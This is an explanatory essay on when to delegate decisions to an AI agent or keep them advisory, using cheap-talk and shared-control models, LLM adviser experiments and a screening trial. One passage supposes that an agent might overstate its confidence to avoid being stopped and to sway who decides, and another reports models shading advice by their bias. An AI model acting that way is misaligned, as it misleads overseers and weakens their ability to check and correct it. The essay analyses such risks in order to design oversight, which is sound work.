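# Delegating some decisions to an AI agent while keeping others advisory

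## Advice, delegation and decisions with several parts

To delegate is to hand over the right to decide. Economists have studied delegation mostly inside firms and governments, where a head office lets a branch manager set prices or a legislature lets an agency write detailed rules. The main reason to delegate is that the other party usually knows more about the matter, but that party may also want something slightly different. Keeping the decision and asking for advice doesn't remove this problem, because someone who wants a different outcome also has a reason to slant the advice. Anyone who uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, faces the same choice between delegating and asking for advice.

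A company might have an AI agent maintain its web service. The agent reads the logs, edits the code and runs the tests on its own, but it can only recommend whether to release a new version to customers or spend money on extra servers. A manager makes those two decisions. This division gives the agent the small decisions and leaves the large ones to the manager. Whether it is the right division depends on how much she would lose on the decisions she delegates and on those she keeps. Her losses on the decisions she keeps depend on how good the agent's advice is, which can change with the decisions she has delegated.

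### The vocabulary

The manager is the principal, who starts with the authority and decides what to delegate. The agent is the better-informed party. In the economic models it may be a division head or an expert committee, and here it is a program. Suppose the decision is how much server capacity to buy, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the largest purchase under discussion). The right amount, called the state θ, depends on traffic patterns that the agent can see but the manager can't. If the manager knew θ, she would buy exactly that amount. The agent prefers θ + b, where b is its bias.

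An agent can be biased without bad intent. If its training or instructions reward uptime but don't penalise spending on hardware, it will favour more capacity than the manager would buy on the same facts.

Her loss is the squared distance between what happens and what she would have wanted if she had been informed, averaged over the possible states. If 0.5 was right, buying 0.6 gives a loss of 0.01 and buying 0.7 gives a loss of 0.04, so one miss of 0.2 is worse than two misses of 0.1. With several decisions, her total loss is the sum of the losses from each.

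In an advisory decision, the principal hears the agent and then decides herself. The advice is cheap talk if the agent gives up nothing to offer it, she cannot verify it, and it binds nobody. A recommendation to buy four more servers is close to cheap talk if the manager has no time to repeat the analysis behind it. Under delegation, the agent acts, either with full freedom or within a delegation set, which is a list or range of permitted actions. Delegation also requires commitment, meaning that the principal sticks to her rule even after she learns what the agent knows.

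### One decision: a vague adviser or a biased decider

Suppose first that the agent only advises, and that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the manager believed its reports, the agent would have a reason to misreport θ. With b = 0.1 and θ = 0.5, it would report 0.6 and get exactly what it wanted. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would do better by reporting 0.7, and so on, so the agent can't credibly communicate the exact value of θ.

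A vague one can. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium the adviser divides the possible states into ranges and reveals, in effect, only which range the true state lies in. (Their theorem stands, though Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect steps in the original proof and replaced them.)

A short calculation gives the ranges. Suppose the agent has two messages, "low" for states below some cutoff t and "high" for states above it. The manager buys the midpoint of the reported range, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". For the agent to use the messages as intended, it must be indifferent between them when the state is exactly t, so its preferred purchase, t + b, must lie halfway between the two amounts. Solving gives t = 1/2 − 2b. With b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and the manager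 buys either 0.15 or 0.65. When the state is at the cutoff, the agent wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts.

The upper range has to be more than twice as wide as the lower one. If "high" meant something narrow and very high, like 0.9, the manager could trust it only if an agent that saw a middling state did not say it. But the agent's upward bias gives it a reason to say "high" when that overstates the truth only slightly.

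At a bias of b = 0.1, the agent can convey at most two ranges. With a uniform state, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out this rule and the resulting losses. Three ranges would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1, the length of the whole scale. The average squared error within a range of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that range with probability ℓ, so the total loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the ranges. For ranges of 0.3 and 0.7, this is 0.031. Without advice, the manager buys 0.5 every time and loses an average of 1/12, or 0.083.

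The figure of 0.031 is also the best case for advice. There is always another equilibrium in which the agent's messages carry no information and the manager ignores them, and the model does not guarantee that the two parties will reach the better one.

If the agent decides instead, it buys θ + 0.1 in every state, so the manager's loss is b² = 0.010, about a third of her loss under the best advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds more generally that a principal does better to hand over control than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025) describes the choice as one between an unbiased but noisy result when the principal keeps the decision and an informed but biased one when she delegates it.

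| Bias b | Ranges the best advice can convey | Loss with best advice | Loss with full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

A less biased agent gives more informative advice, but as the bias b shrinks, the loss from delegation falls much faster than the loss from relying on advice. For small b, the principal loses roughly b/3 with the best advice and b² with delegation, so at b = 0.01 she loses over thirty times as much by keeping the decision. With only two messages, the loss under advice is b² + 1/48, which exceeds the delegation loss by 1/48. In this setting, delegation is better for the principal whenever advice conveys any information.

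Advice conveys no information once the bias b reaches 0.25, because the cutoff 1/2 − 2b drops to zero. Delegation remains better until b reaches about 0.289, above which the loss from delegating, b², exceeds the loss from deciding alone, 1/12. At b = 0.3 the manager loses 0.090 by delegating and 0.083 by deciding alone, so she does slightly better by keeping the decision, even though the agent's recommendation gives her no information.

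That last comparison assumes that delegation is all or nothing. The manager could instead let the agent buy any amount up to a cap. For a uniform state and a bias below one half, the best cap is 1 − b, a result that Foerster and Habermacher trace to earlier work on delegation sets. The cap applies only when θ is high, where the agent might otherwise buy more than the manager could ever want. It reduces her loss to b² − 4b³/3. At b = 0.1 this hardly matters (0.0087 instead of 0.0100), but at b = 0.3 it cuts the loss from 0.090 to 0.054, well below the 0.083 from deciding alone. A large bias is therefore a weaker reason to keep a decision than it appears from the table, provided the principal can set a sensible limit and keep to it.

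Holding to it is the hard part. Suppose the manager has delegated the purchase and sees the agent order 0.6. She knows the bias, infers that θ is 0.5, and would like to trim the order. If she does so, the agent will expect it next time, and its order becomes one more message for her to interpret. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, notes that when a principal can reverse the agent's choices, the agent selects only what she will let stand, and the outcomes match those of cheap talk. A company that calls a decision delegated but routinely overrules it after the fact has, in these terms, an advisory decision. (An approval gate, under which a proposal takes effect only if someone accepts it, is different again, because there the principal can refuse but cannot substitute her own choice.)

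### How much weight the comparison can bear

Dessein's result depends on strong assumptions: the principal knows the size and direction of the agent's bias, and the agent knows the state perfectly. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that if the bias depends on something only the agent knows, advice can become more informative, and either advice or delegation can be the better choice.

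Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested such a case in the laboratory. A manager chose among three projects, and a worker knew which of four states held. In three states both wanted the same project; in the fourth their preferences were opposed. Managers could either keep the decision and hear a message from the worker, or delegate it and rule out any projects they chose. Those who delegated imposed tighter restrictions when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. However, the choice between advice and delegation showed no significant, consistent relation to how well interests were aligned, and managers often kept authority. Keeping it was more reasonable than the table above suggests, because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted mainly when they clashed. Advice therefore carried more information than the standard (pure-strategy) equilibria allow.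 Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suspect that a modest share of credulous managers was enough to make it worthwhile for workers to keep their messages largely truthful.

The evidence on AI agents is more direct and departs even further from the theory. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the adviser in this same game. Each model was given the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, and sent one message. The models typically reported the state plus their bias (θ + b) rather than a range. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports lay within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale where 1 means that the message reveals the state completely, the best equilibrium at b = 0.12 reaches 0.18, while the models averaged 0.82, excluding one that too often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

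This partly favours advisory arrangements. A manager who knows that the agent adds 0.12 can subtract it and recover θ almost exactly, which is better than either column of the table. But she may not know the number. In the experiment, the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to pairs of messages and true states, and a real manager may not have such a record. If she takes the recommendation at face value, she buys θ + b and loses b², the same as under full delegation, and she also has to read the recommendation.

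A second reason for caution is that vagueness would have hurt the models themselves against a receiver of that kind, so the experiment does not show what they would do when vagueness would benefit them. Some of them could certainly be vague. When told how many ranges the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages. The equilibrium losses are best read as a warning about advisers that have learned to play the game well, not as a description of how current models usually behave.

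### What changes when there are several decisions

Each decision that can be assigned separately is a dimension. The agent in the example has several: how much of the code to rewrite, how long to test, how many customers should receive a new version first, and how much capacity to buy. With one dimension, the principal chooses only whether to delegate it. With two, she can also decide one herself and leave the other to the agent, which is known as shared control.

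Suppose two decisions depend on unrelated facts, and the agent's bias is 0.1 on the first and 0.3 on the second. If the principal delegates both, her loss is 0.100. If she keeps both, it is 0.114, since she gets two-message advice on the first and none on the second. Her loss is lowest, at 0.093, when she delegates the first and keeps the second, because each decision then goes to the party whose choice would produce the smaller loss.

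This sum works because the decisions are separable: the best choice on one does not depend on what anyone chooses on the other. The wording of an error message and the server budget are like that. Linked decisions are not, and Alonso gives a compact way to write the link. If the two actions are y₁ and y₂, and for simplicity both should respond to the same θ, the principal's payoff (up to a constant) is

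−(y₁ − θ)² − (y₂ − θ)² + 2λy₁y₂.

The last part is the interaction term, whose direction and strength are measured by λ, a number between −1 and 1. For any given y₂, the principal's best y₁ is θ + λy₂. When λ is above 0, the decisions are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of increasing the other. Testing and releasing are plausibly complements, since a thoroughly tested version is worth sending to more customers. When λ is below 0, the decisions are substitutes. For example, rewriting slow code and buying servers both make the service faster, so the more code the agent rewrites, the less an additional server adds. When λ is 0, the decisions are separable.

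When the decisions are linked, even a perfectly informed principal no longer aims at θ on each dimension. If θ is 0.4 and λ is 0.2, her best choice is 0.5 on both, because each action makes the other more worthwhile. So when the agent controls one of the two, she must predict what it will do before choosing her own action.

In the example, each pair has one decision the agent makes alone (testing or rewriting) and one the manager makes after hearing the agent's advice (releases or servers). Alonso observes that Dessein's model has only one decision, which the agent either advises on or makes, so who holds authority cannot affect how informative the advice is. With two decisions, the agent can make one and advise on the other, and its control over the first changes what it gains by exaggerating about the second. Whether this makes its advice better or worse depends on the sign of λ.

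The principal can also link decisions that are otherwise unrelated. Kleiner's *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2026) studies two separable decisions with independent, uniformly distributed states, where the agent wants more than the principal on both. If the bias on each is one half or more, delegating them separately is no better for the principal than fixing both actions in advance. But she can gain by fixing only their total and letting the agent choose the split. The agent then can't increase both actions, but can still use its knowledge of which decision needs more.

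That trick exploits a relation between the agent's biases, which is the other thing that having several decisions adds to the problem. An agent may be biased on one decision and perfectly aligned on another. It may push both upward, as an agent rewarded for uptime would by asking for more testing and more servers. It may also push one up and the other down, asking for more servers and fewer releases because it likes spare capacity and releases cause outages. Even when the principal does not know the biases in advance, they may be positively correlated, so if the agent turns out to over-test, she has reason to discount its next request for servers.

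## Choosing what to hand over when decisions do not affect one another

When decisions do not affect one another, the manager can assign each one to whichever party's choice would produce the smaller loss. This also requires the agent to send a separate message about each decision. If the agent can rank one request above another, a single message informs the manager about both, and how much she knows about one decision may then depend on whether she has kept control of the other.

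Higher stakes increase the harm from the agent's bias and from the manager's ignorance in the same proportion, so it isn't obvious that a decision's importance favours either delegating it or keeping it. Many people would still delegate the small decisions and keep the big ones, as the company with the web service does.

### When high stakes justify keeping a decision

Let w be the weight of a decision, meaning what each unit of squared error costs the principal. If she delegates, she loses w·b². If she keeps the decision, she loses w·v + c, where v is the average squared error left after she has heard the advice and c is the cost of reviewing it. She should keep the decision only if

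w(b² − v) > c.

(This is a derivation made here from the definitions, not a published result.)

If b = 0.3, v = 0.02 and c = 0.7, then b² − v is 0.07 and the threshold is w = 10. At w = 5, she loses 0.45 by delegating the decision and 0.80 by keeping it. At w = 50, the loss is 4.5 if she delegates and 1.7 if she keeps it. The threshold exists because the review takes the same half-hour whatever the stakes, while the benefit of a more accurate choice grows with them.

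All of this assumes that b² is larger than v. If the bias is 0.1, b² is only 0.01, and the manager's own choice after a review is worse on average than the agent's. Delegating is then better at every stake, and its advantage grows as the stakes rise, so a manager who reviews a decision herself because it is important ends up worse off. At w = 1,000, she would lose 10 by delegating and 20.7 by keeping the decision.

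This holds in the uniform cheap-talk model whenever advice conveys any information. Cheap talk could not produce v = 0.02 at b = 0.3, because it leaves an error of 0.083 at that bias. That figure must come from the manager's own checks, such as reading the traffic logs or comparing past recommendations with what happened. If her review cost 0.7 and she learned nothing from it, the threshold would be 105 instead of 10.

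High stakes alone do not justify keeping a decision. The manager also needs another reason, which may be that the agent is more biased on important decisions. For example, an agent rewarded for uptime has little reason to slant the wording of an error message but a strong reason to slant the server budget. Or the manager may know more about the important decisions because they depend on the company's finances rather than its code.

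She can also review important decisions more thoroughly. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the half-hour review leaves an error of 0.02, but a longer review costing 7 would cut the error to 0.005. The longer review beats delegation when w × 0.005 exceeds 7, that is, when w is above 1,400. High stakes can therefore justify keeping a decision even when the agent is nearly unbiased, as long as some review leaves less error than the agent's bias does.

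Capping the agent's purchases can also improve delegation. At b = 0.3, the best cap reduces the loss to 0.054. This raises the threshold from 10 to about 21, so a manager who can set that cap can delegate decisions with about twice the stakes.

Real agents also make mistakes, which the model has so far ruled out. If the agent misjudges the state, its error adds to the loss from delegating the decision. The agent's recommendation would contain the same error, so it also adds to the loss from keeping the decision unless the manager catches it in review. A high error rate is therefore a reason to keep a decision only to the extent that the manager can spot the errors.

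In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list task features that bear on how much authority to transfer, and several fit into the inequality. Criticality, the severity of a failure, corresponds to w. Reversibility lowers w, because a mistake that someone can undo does less harm than a permanent one; they contrast drafting an email with sending one. Verifiability lowers c and v. They want tighter control over irreversible actions, and either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight for tasks that are hard to verify. A decision that is both critical and hard to verify is difficult to allocate, because the stakes favour keeping it while the cost and poor quality of the review favour delegating it.

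Tomašev and colleagues also ask how many agents one person can oversee without tiring or making too many errors. If the manager's fortieth review of the day is slower or more careless than her first, c and v depend on how many decisions she has kept. Decisions that are otherwise unrelated then compete for her attention, and she should spend it where a review saves the most per hour.

### Cases that look alike

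The inequality assumes that the manager can recognise and assign each decision individually. In practice she assigns types of decision, such as "purchases under $500", and cases of the same type can differ a lot. Suppose 99 purchases out of 100 have a weight of 1, and the other, which commits the company to a long contract, has a weight of 2,000. With the earlier figures (b = 0.3, v = 0.02, c = 0.7), her loss is 189 if she delegates all 100 and 112 if she reviews them all, so she should keep the whole category, even though 99 of the reviews are not worth doing. If she could pick out the contract and review only that, her loss would be about 50. The same problem arises with permission tiers in AI products, which sort an agent's actions by type.

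*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this problem in which the machine has no bias and errs only because it lacks information. The person sees some features of a case and the machine sees others. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and she must treat them alike. She hands over each category in which the machine's expected loss is lower than her own, and the machine then acts without review.

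The worked example has 16 equally likely cases, arranged in a table. The person can identify a case's row, and the machine can identify its column. Each entry is the correct action for that case.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The person's best choice is the average of the row, which is always right in row C. In the other rows she chooses 12 and has an average squared error of 272. A machine built to be as accurate as possible on its own chooses the average of each column: 14, 12, 40 and 10. Its average squared error is 70 in rows A and D, 78 in row B and 590 in row C, so she hands over A, B and D and keeps C.

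She will sometimes regret this. In row B, column 1, the right action is 0, and the machine chooses 14 where she would have chosen 12, which is slightly better. But she cannot tell that case apart from the other three in the row, where the machine does at least as well as she would.

The designer can also improve the machine by leaving row C, where it never acts, out of the averages. Including row C makes the machine's choices in columns 1, 2 and 4 too high. Without row C, the machine chooses 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0, and the team's average loss over all 16 cases falls from 54.5 to 5.3. But if the redesigned machine decided every case alone, it would do worse than the original, with a loss of 268 instead of 202. A company that picks its agent by overall accuracy may therefore pick the wrong one for the decisions it means to delegate. Greenwood and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how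 much worse the team can do with the machine that is best on its own.

A designer could look for the better machine by observing which categories people hand over, retraining on those, and repeating. Greenwood and colleagues show that this process settles on a design that isn't necessarily the best, though in their simulations it often came close. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general because the designer has to search over sets of categories, but there are efficient methods for special cases, such as when the person or the machine observes only a few features. The analysis assumes that the person knows whether she or the machine does better in each category. A manager with a new agent doesn't know this yet, and once she has delegated a category, she may no longer make enough of those decisions to find out.

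### Letting the AI choose which cases reach a person

The agent may be able to tell cases apart when the manager cannot. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether an AI's confidence is a good basis for sorting them. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false and earned more for accurate answers. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities against the known answers so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with a score of 0.7 were true.

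In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one. The researchers could then estimate how often people were right at each level of AI confidence and compare that with the AI's own accuracy. People did better than the AI when it was unsure, with a probability between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. At 0.5, where the AI's answer is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time.

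These people had the AI's assessment as well as whatever they knew or looked up, so if they had weighed the two properly, they would have done at least as well as the AI alone. Instead, their error after receiving its advice was larger than the AI's own, even though the AI was unbiased and its probabilities were accurate. This is the case described above in which delegation is better at every stake.

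The main cause was overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that accuracy would have risen by 1.7 percentage points if participants had correctly judged the quality of their own information, but by only 0.1 points if they had given the AI's information its proper weight. An earlier study by Agarwal and others found that professional radiologists discounted the AI's information but were not overconfident, so the cause may differ between amateurs and experts. Participants in the newer study also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI rated it equally likely to be true or false, though this reduced accuracy only slightly.

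In the second stage, new participants worked under five arrangements. The table adds the AI's accuracy if it had decided everything.

| Who decides | What the person sees | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides every case | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| Person decides every case | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| Person decides every case | One of three levels of AI probability | 72.5% |
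| AI decides every case | – | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, person decides the rest | Only the share of true statements among the rest | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, person decides the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

When people decided every case, seeing the AI's probability helped them considerably. Once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest made no detectable difference (the gap of 0.2 points is well within the noise), because the probability carried little information on those cases. The gain came from assigning each case to whichever of the two, person or AI, was better suited to decide it.

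In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues projected the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, a newer model than GPT-4o. They combined Sol's answers with their estimate of how people respond to AI probabilities, rather than running the experiment again. Sol alone classifies 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best division of labour sends 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but improves accuracy by only 0.4 points, down from 2.3. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The 86.4% figure probably understates Sol's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked were statements with a wrong or ambiguous label.

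These accuracy figures leave out the time spent on review. Reviewing 13.9% of cases to gain 0.4 points yields one additional correct answer for about every 35 reviews. At 47 seconds per review, the average in the first stage, each error avoided takes about 27 minutes of work. That is worthwhile if the error is a wrongly denied medical claim, but not if it is a mislabelled photograph. When the difference in accuracy is small, the choice therefore depends on c and w.

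One obstacle to using this method with an AI agent at work is that the experiment counted every error equally. An agent that is 95% sure about deleting a database should probably still ask a person first. As the stakes rise, the agent has to send a wider range of cases to a person, again assuming that the person improves on the agent's choice.

The other obstacle is that an agent's confidence scores may be biased. GPT-4o's probabilities had no effect on its rewards, and the researchers had tens of thousands of labelled statements with which to correct them. But an agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks may overstate its confidence to avoid being stopped. It can then exaggerate without penalty to influence who decides, and a manager with no record of outcomes cannot correct for this.

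### A screening trial with both kinds of decision

A Swedish trial used an AI's score to sort cases with much higher stakes. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one supported by AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

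*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up about 7% of the total. So the AI alone decided how many radiologists would read a mammogram, while radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

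| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Detection rose by 29% and the number of readings fell by 44%, with only seven more false alarms (772 against 765). The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a negative result, because they indicate what screening missed. The AI group had 82 and the other group had 93. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial aimed to rule out an increase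 of 20% or more and did so, but it did not establish a decrease.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the delegated decision from the effect of the advice, because both applied to every woman in the AI group. Besides choosing the number of readers, the AI marked suspicious areas on examinations with a score of 8 or more, and radiologists saw the risk score as they read. They also had instructions to recall the highest-scoring 1% or so unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk cases and less likely to raise false alarms in low-risk ones.

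From the numbers, I think the sorting reduced the workload and the advice helped readers find more cancers, since removing a second reader is unlikely to increase detection.

 No group received only one of the two, however, so this remains a guess.

Other trials add a little evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, includes a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram with or without AI support. Detection was 13.8% higher with AI support, which is consistent with advice alone helping radiologists find more cancers. The review also includes a study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection was no worse. The reviewers calculated a combined estimate for these studies and the Swedish trial but advise against using it because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

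It is also unclear how much the women benefited from having radiologists decide on recall. Radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women in the AI group, and only 38.9% of those whose scores the AI had flagged as extra high. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision. Automatic recall at a score of 10 would have been a bad rule, since it would have recalled more than three times as many women. But a hospital could choose a stricter cutoff, and the trial did not test one. The trial supports this division of labour over standard double reading, but it does not show whether another division would do better.

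### What people want to keep for themselves

People may also divide decisions between themselves and an agent in a way that does not minimize their losses. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (the entire task).

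Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) scored highest. Mental health and emotional support scored lowest (1.51), and 32% of answers in that area were "none". Across all areas, 16% of answers were "none" and 15% were "the entire amount", so most answers fell in between. Opinion was divided on personal finance, with 17% of answers for complete automation and 19% for none.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. Two questions came close to measuring stakes by asking how much the task affected the respondent's own long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. Neither predicted willingness to delegate once Wheeler and colleagues had accounted for trust, area of life and other factors. Stakes may still influence how far people trust an agent, but importance by itself seems to explain little about which decisions they keep.

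Many respondents wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final decision. One wanted it to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and present it as a recurring preference, but only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override, while 48% were requests for the agent to carry out the task or produce the result. The tasks were also hypothetical, and most respondents already liked AI and used it often, so people with less experience might set different limits.

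People may also want to keep a decision for reasons unrelated to errors. In the survey, those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it. For someone who enjoys planning a holiday or choosing a recipe, the cost of review c is negative, which can reverse the stakes rule. Suppose the agent would choose better (b² = 0.01 and v = 0.02), but making the choice herself is worth 0.7 to her. She should then keep small decisions, with w below 70, and delegate large ones, with w above 70.

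## Sharing control over decisions that affect one another

When two decisions affect each other, the manager can't assign them one at a time, because who controls one affects how much the agent exaggerates when it advises on the other. Alonso shows that a manager can gain by giving up a decision she would otherwise keep, because the agent then gives her better advice on the other one. He calls this trading control for information. It can pay off when the decisions are complements, but only if the agent's bias is neither very small nor very large.

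### Two decisions, three arrangements

Suppose the company has a new version of its software. Someone has to decide how many customers will receive it (y₁) and how much to test it first (y₂). The state θ is the value of the new version, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A more valuable version deserves both a wider release and more testing. The two decisions are also complements, as before.

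With the payoff introduced earlier, the manager's best choice on each decision is θ plus λ times the other choice. If λ is 0.5 and θ is 0.4, she would choose 0.8 on both, because 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. (The units are arbitrary, so a choice can exceed 1.)

The agent's payoff is the same as the manager's, except that the agent aims at (1 + a)θ instead of θ. An agent rewarded for the success of new features might have a = 0.25. At θ = 0.4, it would choose 1.0 for both decisions. This bias is proportional to the state, unlike the fixed bias b used so far, so the manager and the agent agree completely about a worthless version and disagree most about a very valuable one.

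Alonso assumes that the manager can commit only to who makes each decision. She can keep both decisions and ask the agent for advice, or delegate both, in which case the agent has no reason to tell her anything. They can also share control, with the agent advising her before she sets the release and the agent sets the testing. They choose at the same time, so she can't learn about θ by watching how much the agent tests.

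### Why the agent exaggerates less

If the manager makes both decisions and believes a report r, she chooses 2r for both the release and the testing. When θ is 0.4, the agent wants 1.0 on both, so it would like her to believe that θ is 0.5, a 25% exaggeration. In general, the incentive to exaggerate, B, equals a.

Now let the agent control the testing, and assume for now that both know θ is 0.4. The manager's best release is 0.4 + 0.5y₂, and the agent's best amount of testing is 0.5 + 0.5y₁. Both equations hold only when the release is about 0.87 and testing is about 0.93. She releases more widely than her ideal of 0.8 because she expects more testing than she would have ordered.

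She therefore responds more strongly to the agent's report, choosing a release of 2.17r instead of 2r. The agent still wants a release of 1.0, and it can set the testing to match. To get that release, it now only needs her to believe that θ is 0.46, so it exaggerates by about 15% instead of 25%.

In general, under shared control, the manager multiplies the value she believes by (1 + λ(1 + a))/(1 − λ²). The agent would like her to choose (1 + a)θ/(1 − λ). Dividing the second expression by the first gives the value it wants her to believe, which is θ(1 + B) with

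B = a/(1 + λ(1 + a)).

When λ is 0, B equals a, and control over one decision does not affect the advice on the other. When λ is above 0, B is smaller than a.

The manager could not get the same improvement by keeping both decisions and promising to respond more strongly, because the agent knows she would prefer to go back to 2r once she had heard the report. Delegating the testing makes the stronger response credible, because a wider release is then in her own interest.

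As in the earlier model of advice, the agent can credibly report only a range, not an exact value. Here each range is longer than the one below it by 4B times the boundary between them. Because the two parties agree when θ is 0, the ranges can keep getting shorter towards 0, and there is no limit to how many fit. If the manager makes both decisions, the top range runs from 0.38 to 1 and the next from 0.15 to 0.38. Under shared control, they run from 0.47 to 1 and from 0.22 to 0.47.

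Alonso measures the quality of advice by the share of the variance of θ that remains after the manager has heard it. In the most informative equilibrium, for B above 0, that share is

4B/(4B + 3).

With a = 0.25 and λ = 0.5, it falls from 25% when she decides both to 17% when they share control.

Sharing control has the opposite effect when the decisions are substitutes. Rewriting slow code and buying servers are substitutes, and both should increase with expected traffic. Let θ now be that traffic, with a = 0.25 as before and λ = −0.4. If the agent controls the rewriting, the manager expects it to rewrite more than she would have ordered, so she buys fewer servers for any given report. At θ = 0.4 she would ideally buy 0.29, but under shared control she buys 0.24 if she believes the true figure. The agent wants her to buy 0.36, which would require convincing her that θ is 0.6. Its incentive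 to exaggerate has doubled to 50%, and the uncertainty left after its advice rises from 25% to 40%.

Taking an agent's wishes into account doesn't always make it more candid. Alonso notes that it nearly always would, even for substitutes, if the manager made both choices herself but could bind herself to make one of them by the agent's rule. The agent's report would then influence both choices, and an exaggeration would push the one that already suited it too far. An agent that controls the rewriting itself doesn't face that problem, because its message only has to influence the server purchase.

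### What the better advice is worth

Each loss below is the manager's shortfall from what she could achieve if she knew θ herself, in units of the variance of θ. At λ = 0.5, she would lose 4.00 by making both decisions without advice. The agent's advice removes three quarters of the uncertainty, which reduces the loss to 1.00. If she delegates both decisions, the loss is 8a²/(1 − λ), which is also 1.00.

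The loss under shared control is 0.84. Of this, 4a²/(1 − λ²), or 0.33, arises because both the release and the testing would be higher than she wants even if the agent's advice were perfect. The other 0.51 comes from the uncertainty that remains after the agent's advice.

The loss of 0.33 is only a third of the loss from delegating both decisions, even though she has kept just one, because her control over the release also restrains the testing. The agent gains less from extra testing when the release is smaller than it would have chosen, so at θ = 0.4 it chooses a testing level of about 0.93 instead of 1.0. She has much less of this indirect control when the decisions are substitutes. At λ = −0.4, keeping one decision reduces the loss from bias by only a sixth.

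Her own ignorance also does her less harm when the agent does the testing, because the agent adjusts the testing to the exact value of θ. But without better advice, these two benefits would not have made sharing control the best arrangement here. If the advice had stayed as vague as it was when she decided both, with 25% of the uncertainty left, her loss from sharing control would have been 1.08, more than under either alternative.

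The table gives the results for other biases at λ = 0.5.

| Bias a | Uncertainty left if the manager decides both | Uncertainty left under shared control | Loss if the manager decides both | Loss if the agent decides both | Loss under shared control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 12% | 8% | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 21% | 14% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 17% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
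| 0.30 | 29% | 20% | 1.14 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| 0.40 | 35% | 24% | 1.39 | 2.56 | 1.56 |

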